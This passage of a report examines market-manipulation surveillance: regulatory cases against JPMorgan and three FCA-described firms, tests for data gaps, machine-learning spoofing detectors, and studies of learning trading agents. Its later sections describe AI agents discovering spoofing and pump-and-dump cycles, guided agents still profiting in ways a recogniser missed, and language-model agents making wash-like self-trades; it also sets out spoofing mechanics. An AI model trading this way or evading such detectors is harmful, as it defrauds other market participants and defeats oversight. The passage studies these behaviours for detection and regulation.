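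The exchange also could not fully replace the broker, which may see the same client's orders on other exchanges.

In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action* (2024), CFTC commissioner Johnson wrote that the "enhancements" JPMorgan had promoted in 2020 had failed, and that relying on an outside supplier was no defence. Her first criticism is a little too broad, because the changes to how staff handled alerts may have worked well. The surveillance gap dated from about 2014, when the bank started using the new software, and the bank said that in 2020 it had not known about the gap. But a simple comparison of order counts could have exposed it in any quarter of those seven years.

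Three US regulators penalised the bank in 2024. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2024), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve Board (2024) acted in March, and the CFTC followed in May. The CFTC's penalty was $200 million, but it counted $50 million of the bank's payment to each of the other two regulators towards that sum. The OCC and the Federal Reserve Board gave no credit for the bank's payment to the CFTC.

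| Regulator | Penalty announced | Amount after credits |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | $250.0 million | $250.0 million |
| Federal Reserve | $98.2 million | $98.2 million |
| CFTC | $200.0 million | $100.0 million |
| Total | $548.2 million | $448.2 million |

JPMorgan therefore owed $448.2 million. Adding up the announced penalties counts $100 million twice.

On 29 March 2024, two weeks after the first two penalties, a court dismissed the criminal case from 2020. According to the Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase & Co Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, one of the grounds was that the bank had fully met its obligations.

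Advantage Futures, a smaller broker than JPMorgan, had a similar problem. In September 2023, the CFTC had settled a case with the firm for not making sure its customers' orders were processed for surveillance.

### Three faults at British firms

The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes surveillance faults at three firms, which it calls A, B and C. The faults at A and B affected the detection of insider dealing rather than manipulation, but firms use the same kind of software to detect both.

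Firm A bought a system that raised an insider-dealing alert only if there was both a significant price move and a news story. Nobody had switched on the news feed, so the rule raised no alerts for more than three years. The firm found out when the FCA asked about suspicious trading it had not reported.

Firm B wrote its own software to flag a corporate bond trade if the bond's price then moved by a set percentage within a set time. Because of a coding mistake, the software flagged the trade only if the firm also traded the bond on the day of the price move. This made no difference for popular bonds, which the firm traded nearly every day. But if a client bought a rarely traded bond on Monday and the price jumped on Wednesday, there was no alert unless the firm also traded that bond on Wednesday.

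The mistake went unnoticed for several years because the software raised a reasonable number of good alerts, some of which led to suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs). It was discovered when staff on the trading side reported a concern and compliance found that the software had not flagged the trade.

Firm C had the same kind of problem as JPMorgan. It gave some clients sponsored access to a trading venue and believed their orders were reaching its surveillance system every day, but for several years they were not. Orders that went through the firm itself continued to produce alerts, which may have reassured its staff. The FCA had seen similar gaps at other firms.

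A firm that leaves surveillance to someone else may not know enough about it to notice a fault. In its 2022 newsletter on smaller firms, the FCA described a few British compliance teams that relied on a parent group's surveillance and knew almost nothing about it. When the FCA asked questions, the teams looked into the surveillance and found that it did not work for the British business.

### How good alerts conceal a gap

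Suppose a broker's clients carry out 100 manipulative episodes in a month, 20 through the broker's own systems and 80 through sponsored access, whose orders never reach the surveillance software. The software detects 18 of the 20 episodes in its data, or 90%, and also raises 18 false alerts. Half of its alerts are correct, which most compliance departments would consider very good given how rare manipulation is, but the broker has missed 82 of the 100 episodes.

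The share of all manipulation that the software detects is

*c* × *d*,

where *c* is the share of manipulative episodes that appear in its data and *d* is its detection rate for those episodes. In this example, that is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. Reviewing the 36 alerts, however carefully, tells the broker nothing about *c*. The same 36 alerts would have appeared if the other 80 episodes had never happened.

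If a working feed fails, the number of alerts may drop suddenly, and somebody may ask why. At JPMorgan and the three British firms, the main faults seem to have been there from the start, so there was no earlier period of working surveillance to compare against. One of Firm A's rules produced no alerts at all. This was not obviously wrong in the first few months, since honest clients would have produced the same result, but three years without an alert should have prompted a test.

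Missing data is a bigger problem when looking for coordination, because the evidence may lie in how two traders respond to each other. If a regulator receives complete orders from 90% of trading programs, and the gaps fall at random, it has complete orders from both programs in only about 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9), and from all three in about 73% of groups of three. Real gaps may not be random. JPMorgan's largest gap mostly affected algorithmic trading firms, whose programs an investigator would particularly want to compare.

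### Tests that would have exposed the faults

In 2023 the FCA reviewed how nine investment banks tested their software for detecting front running, in which a trader who knows about a client's order trades ahead of it. Most of the banks had formal procedures and ran some kind of test every year. But about half focused mainly on calibration, which means checking whether the alert thresholds are set correctly.

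Calibration would not have fixed any of the faults above. Firm A could have lowered its price threshold to zero and still had no alerts, because there was no news. Firm B's software would still have ignored bonds that the firm hadn't traded on the day of the price move. Changing the threshold would not have restored the missing orders at Firm C and JPMorgan. The FCA acknowledged that its review covered only nine banks and one type of alert, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

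**Reconciling order counts.** The most direct way to find missing data is to compare the number of order messages in the surveillance system with a count from outside it, such as the exchange's own. In this invented example, the broker compares one day's messages on one exchange:

| How the orders reached the exchange | Exchange's count | Surveillance system's count | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the broker's systems | 800,000 | 800,000 | 0% |
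| Sponsored access | 99,200,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 800,000 | 99.2% |

If the broker checked only the first row, everything would look fine. Comparing completed trades could be just as misleading, because the broker may record those separately for settlement. The trade counts could then match even if every cancelled order was missing, which would make the data useless for detecting spoofing.

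Reconciliation also depends on a full list of venues and connections, because an exchange missing from the list will have no row in the table. The CFTC required JPMorgan to hire a consultant to review both its list of venues and its automated reconciliation. Matching counts don't prove that the data is right, because every order could still arrive with the wrong time or customer.

**Planting known cases.** To check the alert rules, testers can feed in invented trades for which they already know the right answer. Suppose Firm B's software was meant to flag a purchase if the bond's price rose by at least 5% soon afterwards. Testers could try four cases:

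| Price rise | Firm trades the bond on the day of the rise | Correct result | Result with the coding mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Yes | Alert | Alert |
| 8% | No | Alert | No alert |
| 3% | Yes | No alert | No alert |
| 3% | No | No alert | No alert |

Only the second case reveals the mistake. A tester who used only actively traded bonds would probably have missed it, so the planted cases have to include conditions that are not supposed to matter.

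Invented data also has to enter through the same feed as real data. If a tester at Firm A had typed a news story directly into the alert rule, the rule would have worked and no one would have noticed that the news feed was dead. Testers should use a copy of the system, since sending false orders to a live exchange could mislead other traders.

Real cases can serve the same purpose. When a regulator or a trader reports something suspicious, the firm can check whether its software raised an alert. Firms A and B discovered their faults this way, although neither had planned it as a test.

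The FCA found that some firms had introduced faults while changing their software. It suggested that firms consider retesting when they change other systems too, because an update to an order-routing system, for example, could cut off data to the surveillance system. One way to retest is to run the same saved day of orders through the old and new versions, then explain every alert that only one version produces. This comparison alone would not have helped Firm B, because both versions would have contained the same mistake, so the retest also needs to include the planted cases.

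These tests cost little compared with a $448 million bill, and none needs advanced technology. But software could pass them all and still miss a kind of spoof that nobody had thought to test for.

### Reports and enforcement since 2024

The FCA has been receiving fewer STORs. Financial Reporter's *FCA reports drop in suspicious transactions* gives totals of 5,926 for 2018 and 5,455 for 2019, of which 822 concerned manipulation. The total was down to 4,527 in 2024, according to ACA Group's *Key Trends and Takeaways from the 2024 FCA STOR Compliance Report*, and fell 16% to 3,806 in 2025.

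This could mean that suspicious trading fell, that firms were more selective about what they reported, or that their software missed more. The totals don't show which, and a firm with a serious gap may still send plenty of reports, as Firm B did.

The monthly figures are also hard to interpret. The FCA received 43 reports of manipulation in commodities in November 2025, after no more than 16 in any earlier month that year. A jump like this could come from a firm fixing an old gap in its surveillance or from an unusual month in the market.

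In the United States, the OCC ended its order against JPMorgan on 30 March 2026 without giving a reason. The order had required the bank to get the regulator's approval before adding trading venues. In April, Banking Dive reported no sign that the Federal Reserve had ended its own order.

British regulators have continued to find weaknesses. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* describes a 2025 FCA review of ten firms that trade with their own money. Some of them had not updated their surveillance to keep up with their trading, and some had no formal procedure for investigating alerts, according to a summary by the law firm Linklaters. In November 2026, the FCA warned wholesale banks about failures that had led to gaps in monitoring that went undetected, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*.

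## Detectors trained on market data, 2014–2026

A surveillance system that receives every order must still tell a spoof from an honest quote. People set the simple rules described earlier by studying past spoofs and choosing limits for size, distance and time. Researchers have also tried to have programs learn the pattern from market data. Some train a detector on known cases of manipulation, and others train one on normal trading so that it flags anything unusual. A third approach models how orders move prices, then looks for orders that could have made a profit by misleading other traders.

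| Detector learns from | What it needs | What it flags | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases | Reliable examples of manipulation and of honest trading | Orders that resemble past cases | Methods nobody has been caught using |
| Normal trading | A long record with little manipulation in it | Anything unusual | Manipulation common enough to look normal |
| Price movements | Every order, with its price and size | Orders that could profitably mislead others | Schemes that make their money in another market |

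### Learning from known cases

The simplest detector of this kind takes a few measurements of each trader, multiplies each by a weight, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

*z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

The *x*s are the measurements and the *w*s are the weights. Each training example has a label, 1 for manipulation or 0 for honest trading. After scoring an example, the program adjusts every weight slightly:

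new weight = old weight + 0.1 × (label − score) × measurement.

Suppose the only measurement is the one from Coscia's trial, a trader's average order size divided by the average trade size, and training produces *z* = −6 + 0.5 × ratio. Coscia's ratio of about 16 gives a score of 0.88. The other traders' ratios, between 0.91 and 2.64, give scores below 0.01. Neural networks use far more weights and can learn combinations of measurements that people wouldn't think to write down, but they depend on the labels just as much.

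Prosecuted cases, which Do and Putniņš (2023) used, provide the most reliable labels because investigators have often seen the account records and emails. But there are few such cases, and the large number of orders in them makes the data look more varied than it is. Coscia's 450,000 large orders, for example, all came from two programs that one man wrote. If a researcher trained a detector on half of these orders and tested it on the other half, a near-perfect result would show only that the detector could recognise Coscia's trading. A fairer test would leave one trader out of the training data and check whether the detector finds that trader, repeating this for each trader. With 20 cases, each trader would count for five percentage points of the detection rate, so the estimate would be very imprecise.

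Prosecuted cases are also a biased sample. Suppose 1,000 traders are spoofing, and 300 cancel their orders within a second while 700 leave them up for longer. Regulators catch 10% of the fast group and 1% of the slow group, or 30 fast spoofers and 7 slow ones. Fast spoofers then make up 81% of the labelled spoofers but only 30% of all spoofers. The other 963 spoofers go into the training data labelled as honest traders, so training pushes their scores towards zero, and the detector learns to miss the kinds of spoofing that earlier surveillance missed.

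Researchers without prosecuted cases sometimes label the data themselves. *Protecting Retail Investors from Order Book Spoofing using a GRU-based Detection Model* (2021) did this for trading in the cryptocurrency ether. (A GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time.) The paper counted a cancelled order as a spoof only if it was close to the best prices and the price became more volatile. In one episode, these conditions missed some of the orders and the final stretch, when prices moved most, so the researchers marked the episode's start and end by hand.

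These labels reflect the researchers' opinion of what a spoof looks like, so a network trained on them can at best reproduce that opinion. The volatility condition also leaves out illegal spoofs that failed to move the price.

### Learning what normal trading looks like

WatersTechnology's *Will Robots Save Us From Robots?* quotes Tom Gira, then in charge of market regulation at FINRA, who worried most about a manipulative scheme "that we are not even aware of". Labelled cases can't help detect such a scheme, but a detector trained on normal trading might, because its training doesn't require examples of the scheme.

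Many of these detectors use a neural network that compresses a stretch of market data into a short list of numbers, then rebuilds the original from them. After training on ordinary trading, the network rebuilds common patterns well and unusual ones badly. The size of the error can serve as the alert score, or a second program can draw a boundary around the compressed versions of normal trading and flag whatever falls outside it.

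Honest traders do unusual things too. A fund that enters an order ten times too large and cancels it at once would get a high score, and on the day of the flash crash almost everyone's trading was abnormal. Missed manipulation is harder to notice than these false alarms. If several firms spoofed every day during the training period, the detector would score their spoofing as normal.

Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, tested detectors of this kind on layering. They used orders in Cisco, Tesla and Intel shares on Nasdaq from a single day, 2 January 2015. They had no real spoofs, so they wrote a script to insert artificial ones, with buying and selling reversed in some of them:

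1. The script enters a genuine sell order, two to three times the size of an average order, at or just below the best offer.
2. It adds 10 to 15 false buy orders across the five best price levels, each at a higher price than the last. Together they are five to six times the size of an average order.
3. The genuine order trades in full.
4. Between 100 and 500 milliseconds later, the script cancels all the false orders at once.

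The detector examined 25 market events at a time. For each event, it received the prices and sizes at the five best levels on both sides, plus 13 other measurements, such as the average size of recent cancellations. One version of the network trained only on normal orders. The full version also trained on 388 labelled spoof orders, among 1.24 million orders in total, and learned to separate them from normal ones. It first compressed the order-book data with a separate network. In both versions, a final program drew its boundary using only normal trading.

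The test set had 66,524 orders, of which 3,350 belonged to inserted spoofs. The last column follows from the other figures:

| Detector | Spoof orders caught | Alerts that were right | Honest orders wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary around the raw data, no network | 73.9% | 16.0% | about 21% |
| Best network, trained on normal orders only | 73.3% | 23.8% | about 12% |
| Same network, full version | 95.2% | 40.2% | about 7.5% |

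This is a real improvement on the two baselines, but 5% of the test orders were manipulative, far more than any exchange would expect. If one order in 10,000 were manipulative, as in the base-rate example at the start, and the other rates stayed the same, only about one alert in 800 would be right. Lin and Yang chose to weight missed spoofs much more heavily than false alerts. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alerts but miss more spoofs.

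Much of the improvement came from the labels. Lin and Yang's main measure is roughly the share of alerts that are right, averaged over all possible thresholds, and random guessing would score about 0.05. Without the order-book data, the best network scored 0.260 when trained only on normal orders and 0.508 when also trained on labelled spoofs. Adding the compressed order-book data raised this to 0.675, but it lowered another network's score from 0.609 to 0.105.

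The paper's further conclusion, that spoofs deeper in the book are harder to find, has weak support. It relies on a drop in the best score from 0.675 to 0.451 when only spoofs behind the best price counted, but this measure tends to fall whenever there are fewer spoofs to find. The probability that a random spoof order scores higher than a random honest one does not depend on the number of spoofs, and it barely changed, from 0.975 to 0.973.

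### What the inserted spoofs leave out

The artificial spoofs don't look much like those that courts have seen. The script divides the volume of five or six average orders among 10 to 15 false ones, so each false order is about a third to three-fifths of the average size. Sarao's layered orders were typically more than 50 times the average size. Coscia sometimes displayed over 30 times what he traded, while the script displays at most three times what it trades. The test therefore doesn't show whether a detector that finds the script's spoofs would also find Sarao's.

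The other traders in the data can't respond, because their orders were recorded in 2015. The genuine order is scripted to trade even if nobody would have believed the false ones. The test can therefore show that a detector recognises a sequence of orders, but not that the sequence would fool anyone.

The recorded data may also contain manipulation. Lin and Yang chose data with no reported manipulation, but it comes from 2 January 2015, in the middle of the years when Avalon's traders were layering US stocks. They may not have traded these three stocks that day, but if they did, the test counted any alert on their orders as a false alarm.

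The most serious limitation is that the same script produced the 388 spoof orders for training and the 3,350 for testing. The 95.2% result therefore measures how well the detector recognises more spoofs from a script it was trained on. Training on one script and testing on another, written by somebody else, would better show how well it detects new methods, though the test would still cover only methods that two researchers had thought of.

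### Learning which orders could mislead

The third approach is to test whether an order could have earned money by misleading other traders. It grew out of research on how the balance of buy and sell orders predicts the next price. In *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, Tao, Day and colleagues (2020) modelled this balance over several price levels to find the best levels for a spoofer to place false orders.

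The basic calculation is

expected gain = *N* × *m* − *q* × *L*,

where *N* is the number of shares the trader really wants to sell, *m* is how far the false order is expected to raise the price, *q* is the chance that somebody fills the false order, and *L* is the loss if that happens.

A trader with 1,000 shares to sell might consider placing a false buy order for 10,000. If a model fitted to past orders predicts that this order, placed one cent below the best bid, would raise the price by an average of one cent, the trader can expect to receive $10 more for the shares. If the order has a 1% chance of being filled and the trader would then lose $300, the expected loss is $3, which leaves an expected net gain of $7. An order placed ten cents below the best bid would almost never be filled, but it might raise the price by only a twentieth of a cent. The trader would then receive only 50 cents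 more, and trading fees could easily exceed that.

This trade-off matters because the safest place for a false order is usually not the most persuasive one. Lee, Eom and Park (2013) used fixed rules to identify suspected spoofs and found them deep in the order book. A detector that checked only the best prices would miss these orders, while one that weighted all displayed shares equally would overstate the effect of shares far from the best prices.

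A price model needs no labelled examples of spoofing, and it can score an order as soon as it arrives, before anybody knows whether the trader will cancel it. But a pension fund's honest order for 10,000 shares can move the price as far as a spoofer's. The model therefore flags orders that could have misled people. To find the ones that were intended to mislead, an investigator still has to check who placed them and whether the same person traded on the other side.

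The price model can also be wrong about the size of the effect. The average effect that Aldrich and his co-authors estimated for orders like Sarao's is at most about seven cents on a $55,000 E-mini contract over five seconds. Twelve such falls in a row, over a minute, would total less than a dollar, but Sarao made $8.63 per contract on 27 April 2010. A detector built on that average would probably have estimated almost no profit from his orders. Either his orders moved the price more than an ordinary imbalance did, or much of his profit came from something else.

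Averages also go out of date. If other trading programs stopped reacting to large orders far from the best price, the model would keep flagging orders that no longer misled them. If they started reacting to a new signal, the model would miss spoofs that used that signal until someone refitted it.

### When traders change their methods

Traders who learn what triggers alerts can change tactics to avoid them, and published accuracy figures don't account for this. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fast spoofs and 5% of slow ones. If 90% of spoofs are fast, it catches 86% of all spoofs. If traders switch until only 10% are fast, it catches 14%, even though it would still get the same score on the original test.

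The surveillance team would see alerts fall and might take this as a success, because alerts would also fall if the detector had deterred spoofers. Researchers studying Polymarket had the same difficulty explaining why their estimate of wash trading dropped in 2025.

Retraining helps only after somebody has identified examples of the new method. A detector trained on normal trading might flag a method nobody has seen before, but traders who know roughly what counts as normal can stay close to it. The price-based approach may be harder to evade, because a false order has to influence other traders to be profitable. A spoofer can still look for kinds of influence that the model leaves out.

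A better test would give the detector to a second team and pay them for every profitable spoof they get past it in a simulated market. The score would then depend on how much money spoofers could still make, rather than how many old spoofs the detector recognised. Learning agents can search for spoofs the detector misses by trial and error, as the next section describes.

### What regulators run in 2026

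The FCA's primary surveillance system is OneTick Surveillance, a commercial product. A-Team Insight's *UK's Financial Conduct Authority Chooses OneTick Surveillance for Market Oversight* reports that the FCA chose it from 15 bidders. The product has configurable built-in alerts for layering, spoofing, wash trading and other known practices. These alerts sound closer to the rules of the 2010s than to a detector that looks for anything unusual, though the announcement doesn't explain how they work. The supplier says the system can handle growing volumes of data, but gives no detection rate or false-alert rate.

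In August 2025, the CFTC replaced a surveillance system from the 1990s with Nasdaq's, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Enhances Surveillance with Nasdaq Technology* (2025). Finadium's *CFTC boosts market surveillance with Nasdaq tech* quotes Caroline Pham, then acting chair, as saying the new system would give the agency automated alerts and cross-market analytics "for the first time". If that is literally true, the agency brought its cases against Coscia, Sarao and JPMorgan without automated alerts of its own.

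A-Team Insight's *CFTC Deploys Nasdaq Market Surveillance Technology to Strengthen Market Integrity* reports that more than 50 exchanges and 20 regulators already used Nasdaq's technology. Such wide use suggests that customers find it useful, but it also means that a weakness in one standard alert could affect many markets at once, unless customers have adjusted their settings. Nasdaq has announced new AI features for the platform, but a supplier's announcement is weak evidence that these features detect more manipulation.

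The CFTC has also tried building a trained detector. In 2024 its chief data and AI officer, Ted Kaouk, described a pilot that used machine learning to flag patterns of buy and sell orders for review as possible spoofing. The agency was then taking in more than 15 billion records a day, according to FedScoop's *CFTC wants to transform enforcement work through AI and data 'marathon'*. The CFTC doesn't appear to have published results from the pilot, so outsiders can't tell whether the detector worked better than simple rules.

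By April 2026, the CFTC's staff was 20% smaller than at the end of fiscal 2024. Its chairman, Michael Selig, told a congressional committee that AI and other new tools were helping the agency run "more efficiently and effectively than ever before". FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims* reports that the agency's own list of AI uses had only three entries. Some of the tools Selig described were general office software from Microsoft. The Block asked whether the enforcement division was using AI, and the agency did not immediately answer, according to *CFTC turns to AI for crypto registration applications* (2026).

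Other regulators seem to be using AI mostly to help staff read and review material. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies are using it to monitor exposures and communications. In a draft speech from October 2026, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, suggested that AI agents could help review cases and find gaps in intelligence, leaving difficult judgments to people (EconoTimes, *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, 2026). 1LoD's *Forecast 2026*, an industry outlook, describes trading firms' use of AI expanding beyond reducing alerts to quality checks and investigations. These tools could save a lot of time, since most alerts are false, but they can't help with spoofing that never raised an alert.

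S&P Global cites a Cambridge study in which about 28% of financial supervisors said they were using AI agents in some form. That figure includes pilots and isn't specific to market surveillance. S&P Global says the main obstacles include poor data and the need for models that supervisors can explain and defend in court. Explainability matters less at the start of an investigation than at the end, because a regulator could use a score that nobody fully understands to decide whom to investigate, then build its case on the orders, emails and testimony it finds.

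## Trading agents that learn to manipulate, 2016–2026

A programmer wrote Coscia's decoy orders into the code, and Sarao asked a software company for a function that would withdraw his decoy orders. Without any such instruction, a learning agent can happen on a sequence of orders that misleads other traders, and the profit makes it more likely to repeat the sequence. If the reward is based only on profit, it is the same whether the money came from misleading other traders or from a good forecast.

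### Early simulations

An agent can learn to manipulate a market only if prices respond to its orders. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, compared a market where prices responded this way to one where they didn't. The first was a simulation with 900 simple traders, whose expectations depended on a share's underlying value, its recent price trend and chance. An added AI trader made 800 decisions, each time buying one share, selling one or doing nothing.

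Mizuta found the decisions with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It started with 10,000 random lists of 800 decisions, ran each through the market, kept the 400 most profitable, and combined and altered these to produce new lists. After 1,500 rounds of this, the best list had the AI trader buy heavily at the start. The price rose, and trend-followers kept pushing it up after the AI trader slowed its buying. The AI trader then sold at the higher price.

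Mizuta repeated the search with prices that didn't respond to the AI trader's orders. This time the trader mostly bought shares because they were priced below their underlying value. Developers often test trading programs on past prices, which also don't respond to the program's orders. A program trained only by this method, called backtesting, can't learn that its orders move the market. For the same reason, developers can't use a backtest to find out whether a program trained elsewhere would manipulate a real market.

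The experiment shows that accidental manipulation is possible, but not how likely it is. Mizuta ran the search once, and every list faced the same traders with the same random numbers, so the winning list was tailored to that one simulation. The maximum weight the simulated traders could give the recent trend was also 100 times the maximum for underlying value, which made them unusually easy to manipulate.

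An earlier model, described in *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), gave its agent more help by supplying ready-made manipulative actions and calculating when to use them. When spoofing cost the same as honest trading, it was among the best choices in most situations. In some situations, it remained so even if it worked only one time in ten. Raising the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53 made honest trading best in every situation. The agent paid this extra 3.53 every time it manipulated, so a regulator that caught one spoof in 100 would have to impose a fine of 353 to have the same average effect.

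In 2023, *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, modelled a market maker without a built-in spoofing action. It could place a small or large order at the best price on either side, trade immediately, or do nothing. Unfilled orders expired before its next decision. The market maker could still spoof by placing a large buy order and then a sell order.

This sequence can be profitable because the balance of buy and sell orders in the book affects how quickly an order trades. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, a sell order for Cisco at the best price had about an 18% chance of trading within five seconds when buy orders dominated the book, compared with 7% when sell orders did. A market maker with too many shares could therefore improve its chance of selling them by displaying a large buy order first.

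Cartea and colleagues proved that spoofing can be part of the most profitable strategy if two conditions hold:

- When buy orders dominate the book, sell orders are more likely to trade than buy orders.
- When sell orders dominate, buy orders are more likely to trade.

The market maker must also be able to tilt the book with a large order and be willing to risk holding extra shares for a while. Every Nasdaq stock they examined met the conditions. Narrower spreads made spoofing less attractive. In one example using Amazon shares, spoofing paid only when the market maker was better off if its large order traded, because it could quickly resell the shares. (A later section considers what this means for a law based on intent to cancel.)

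The proof assumes that the agent finds the best strategy, but a real program may not. It also assumes that traders react to a false imbalance as they do to an ordinary one. If traders learned to ignore sudden large orders, the gain would shrink.

### Training an agent not to spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), Byrd let an agent discover spoofing and then tried to train it not to spoof. The simulated market had 1,000 traders who relied on their own estimates of a share's value and ten fast traders who used the order book to predict prices.

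Byrd first added a hand-written spoofer and used its orders to train a neural network to recognise spoofing. The network scored each sequence of 20 consecutive actions by one trader between 0 and 1, with higher scores for sequences that looked more like spoofing. Its only inputs were whether each action was an order or a cancellation, and whether it was on the buy or sell side. In a test on about 520,000 sequences, it missed one spoofing sequence and raised 36 false alerts. However, as in Lin and Yang's test, the spoofs used for both training and testing were variations of one hand-written strategy.

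Byrd then replaced the hand-written spoofer with a learning agent. It could buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the current price, refresh or cancel that order, sell its shares, or wait. Its reward was its trading profit, minus a small fee for each request to the exchange. Byrd trained it for ten simulated days, measured its performance over ten more, and repeated the experiment with different random numbers.

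Byrd tried two ways of using the recogniser to guide the agent. One reduced the reward for a profitable trade:

counted profit = actual profit × (1 − recogniser score).

A trade that made $1,000 and scored 0.9 would count as only $100. In the other method, before the agent acted, the recogniser scored the sequence that each possible action would produce, and the agent became less likely to choose actions with high scores.

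| Agent | Average recogniser score | Agent's average daily profit | Average daily loss of the nine slower order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to leave orders waiting | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Free to spoof, no guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Guided by reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Guided before each action | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

Guidance cut the recogniser's score by at least 90% and the agent's profit by about two-thirds. The true loss of profit may be larger, because unguided agents made up to $120,997 a day with smaller orders.

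Byrd concluded that the guided agents made money without learning to spoof. But the experiment defines spoofing as whatever the recogniser scores highly, and the last column of the table shows that the order-book traders lost nearly 50 times as much to the guided agents as to the agent that couldn't leave orders waiting. The guided agents probably still profited because their waiting orders misled these traders, in patterns the recogniser didn't flag.

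Another weakness of the reduced reward is that it shrinks the profit from spoofing but never turns it into a loss. Based on the averages in the table, the unguided strategy would still count as about $15,000 a day after the reduction, far more than the $405 from plain trading. The guided agent gave that strategy up because it found a third one that counted as about $18,500. If plain trading had been the only alternative, the agent would probably have kept spoofing.

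The size of the profits also depends on how the simulated victims behave. The order-book traders lost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day and kept trading the same way, whereas a real firm would stop trading or change its program. The agent also had a large speed advantage, with its messages reaching the exchange in 33 billionths of a second, compared with 21 millionths for the fastest order-book trader.

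Byrd acknowledged that the method can suppress only behaviour the recogniser detects, and suggested using several recognisers together. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes further layers of checks by firms, regulators and independent auditors.

Traders can also adapt to a detector. To model this, Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman (2020) trained a manipulator and a detector against each other. In *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), fixed rules missed manipulative trading that an automated search had found. A trained detector caught all of it but also flagged 15% of a large legitimate market maker's sessions.

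Agents given an ordinary task, with no further training on their profits, may behave differently. Nandi and colleagues gave such tasks to two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 1,680 simulated sessions. The only alerts came when an agent's new order traded with its own waiting order, which looks like a wash trade. With no controls, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30, and a check that rejected such orders stopped it. But each session lasted 12 minutes, with one decision a minute, so the agents had little chance to discover a manipulative strategy by trial and error.

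### Manipulating prices with real trades

An agent can also manipulate prices without cancelling orders. Two studies from July 2026 examine agents that push a price up by buying and then sell at the higher price. Whether this is profitable depends on price impact, which is how far a trade moves the price.

Suppose an agent buys 400 shares in four orders of 100, then sells them all at once. The price starts at $10.00, each purchase raises it by 10 cents, and every order trades halfway through the move it causes. The result depends on how impact grows with the size of an order:

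| | Impact proportional to size | Impact proportional to the square root of size |
|---|---|---|
| Average purchase price | $10.20 | $10.20 |
| Price before the sale | $10.40 | $10.40 |
| Fall caused by selling 400 shares | 40 cents | 20 cents |
| Average sale price | $10.20 | $10.30 |
| Profit | $0 | $40 |

With square-root impact, four small purchases raise the price by more than one large sale lowers it. The example assumes each purchase's effect lasts until the sale. If it faded sooner, the agent would make less or lose money.

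### Can an agent find the opportunity?

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested this in a market where impact grows even more slowly with size. In their model, a trade of size *v* changes the price by

θ × |*v*|^δ, plus random noise,

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. They set δ at 0.1, so a trade ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as far. Each trade also has a temporary cost that rises with its size. With the same costs but δ equal to 1, no plan that started and ended without shares could make money on average.

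The learning agent knew the time, the price and how many shares it held, but not the formula. It had 500 practice rounds of 21 trades and had to finish each round with no shares. Its competitor knew the formula but had to estimate the numbers in it from 500 or 5,000 simulated large orders. The table shows average profit in 1,000 new rounds, in ten-thousandths of a unit of price:

| Random price movement (volatility) | Learning agent | Formula known, 500 orders | Formula known, 5,000 orders | Everything known |
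|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |

At the two lower volatilities, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit, while the competitor with 500 orders lost heavily because its estimates were poor. The agent's profit was only about a fifth of what was possible with full information.

Tsaknaki and colleagues based the highest volatility on Microsoft shares in April 2018, so it is the realistic one. At that level, chance could explain all the gains, even those of the trader who knew everything. Noise in this model makes a profitable plan hard to recognise, although it doesn't reduce the average profit from a fixed plan. The agent's success therefore depended on volatility no more than a fifth of Microsoft's.

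The design also gave the agent considerable help. The published reward formula is

reward = price × *v* − κ × *v*²,

where *v* is positive for a purchase and κ sets the temporary cost. This rewards the agent for buying, although buying costs money. The agent learned to buy for 20 steps, and the rule about finishing with no shares then forced it to sell. When the researchers reversed the first sign, it sold first instead, which is equally profitable in this market. The agent still had to learn to trade in small amounts, since equal purchases pay only below about 0.14 units per step and it could buy up to 15. But it didn't discover the basic plan from profit alone.

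### Is square-root impact necessary?

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) simulated a market of one large institution and 20,000 small investors who tended to follow recent price trends. A small neural network controlled the institution. An evolutionary search tested 40 versions of the network in each of 800 generations, favouring those with the highest return over 2,000 trading days. Daily price changes followed the square root of net demand, with a gradual pull back towards the share's underlying value.

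The evolved institution went through 8 to 11 cycles in each test and made an average return of 37.7%. It made money in all 20 tests, whereas buying and holding lost 33.4%. A typical cycle had four stages:

1. The institution bought heavily for about 26 days.
2. For 38 days it bought and sold at the same time, a form of wash trading that raises the price in this model.
3. It sold its shares over about 130 days.
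4. It waited about 28 days for the price to recover.

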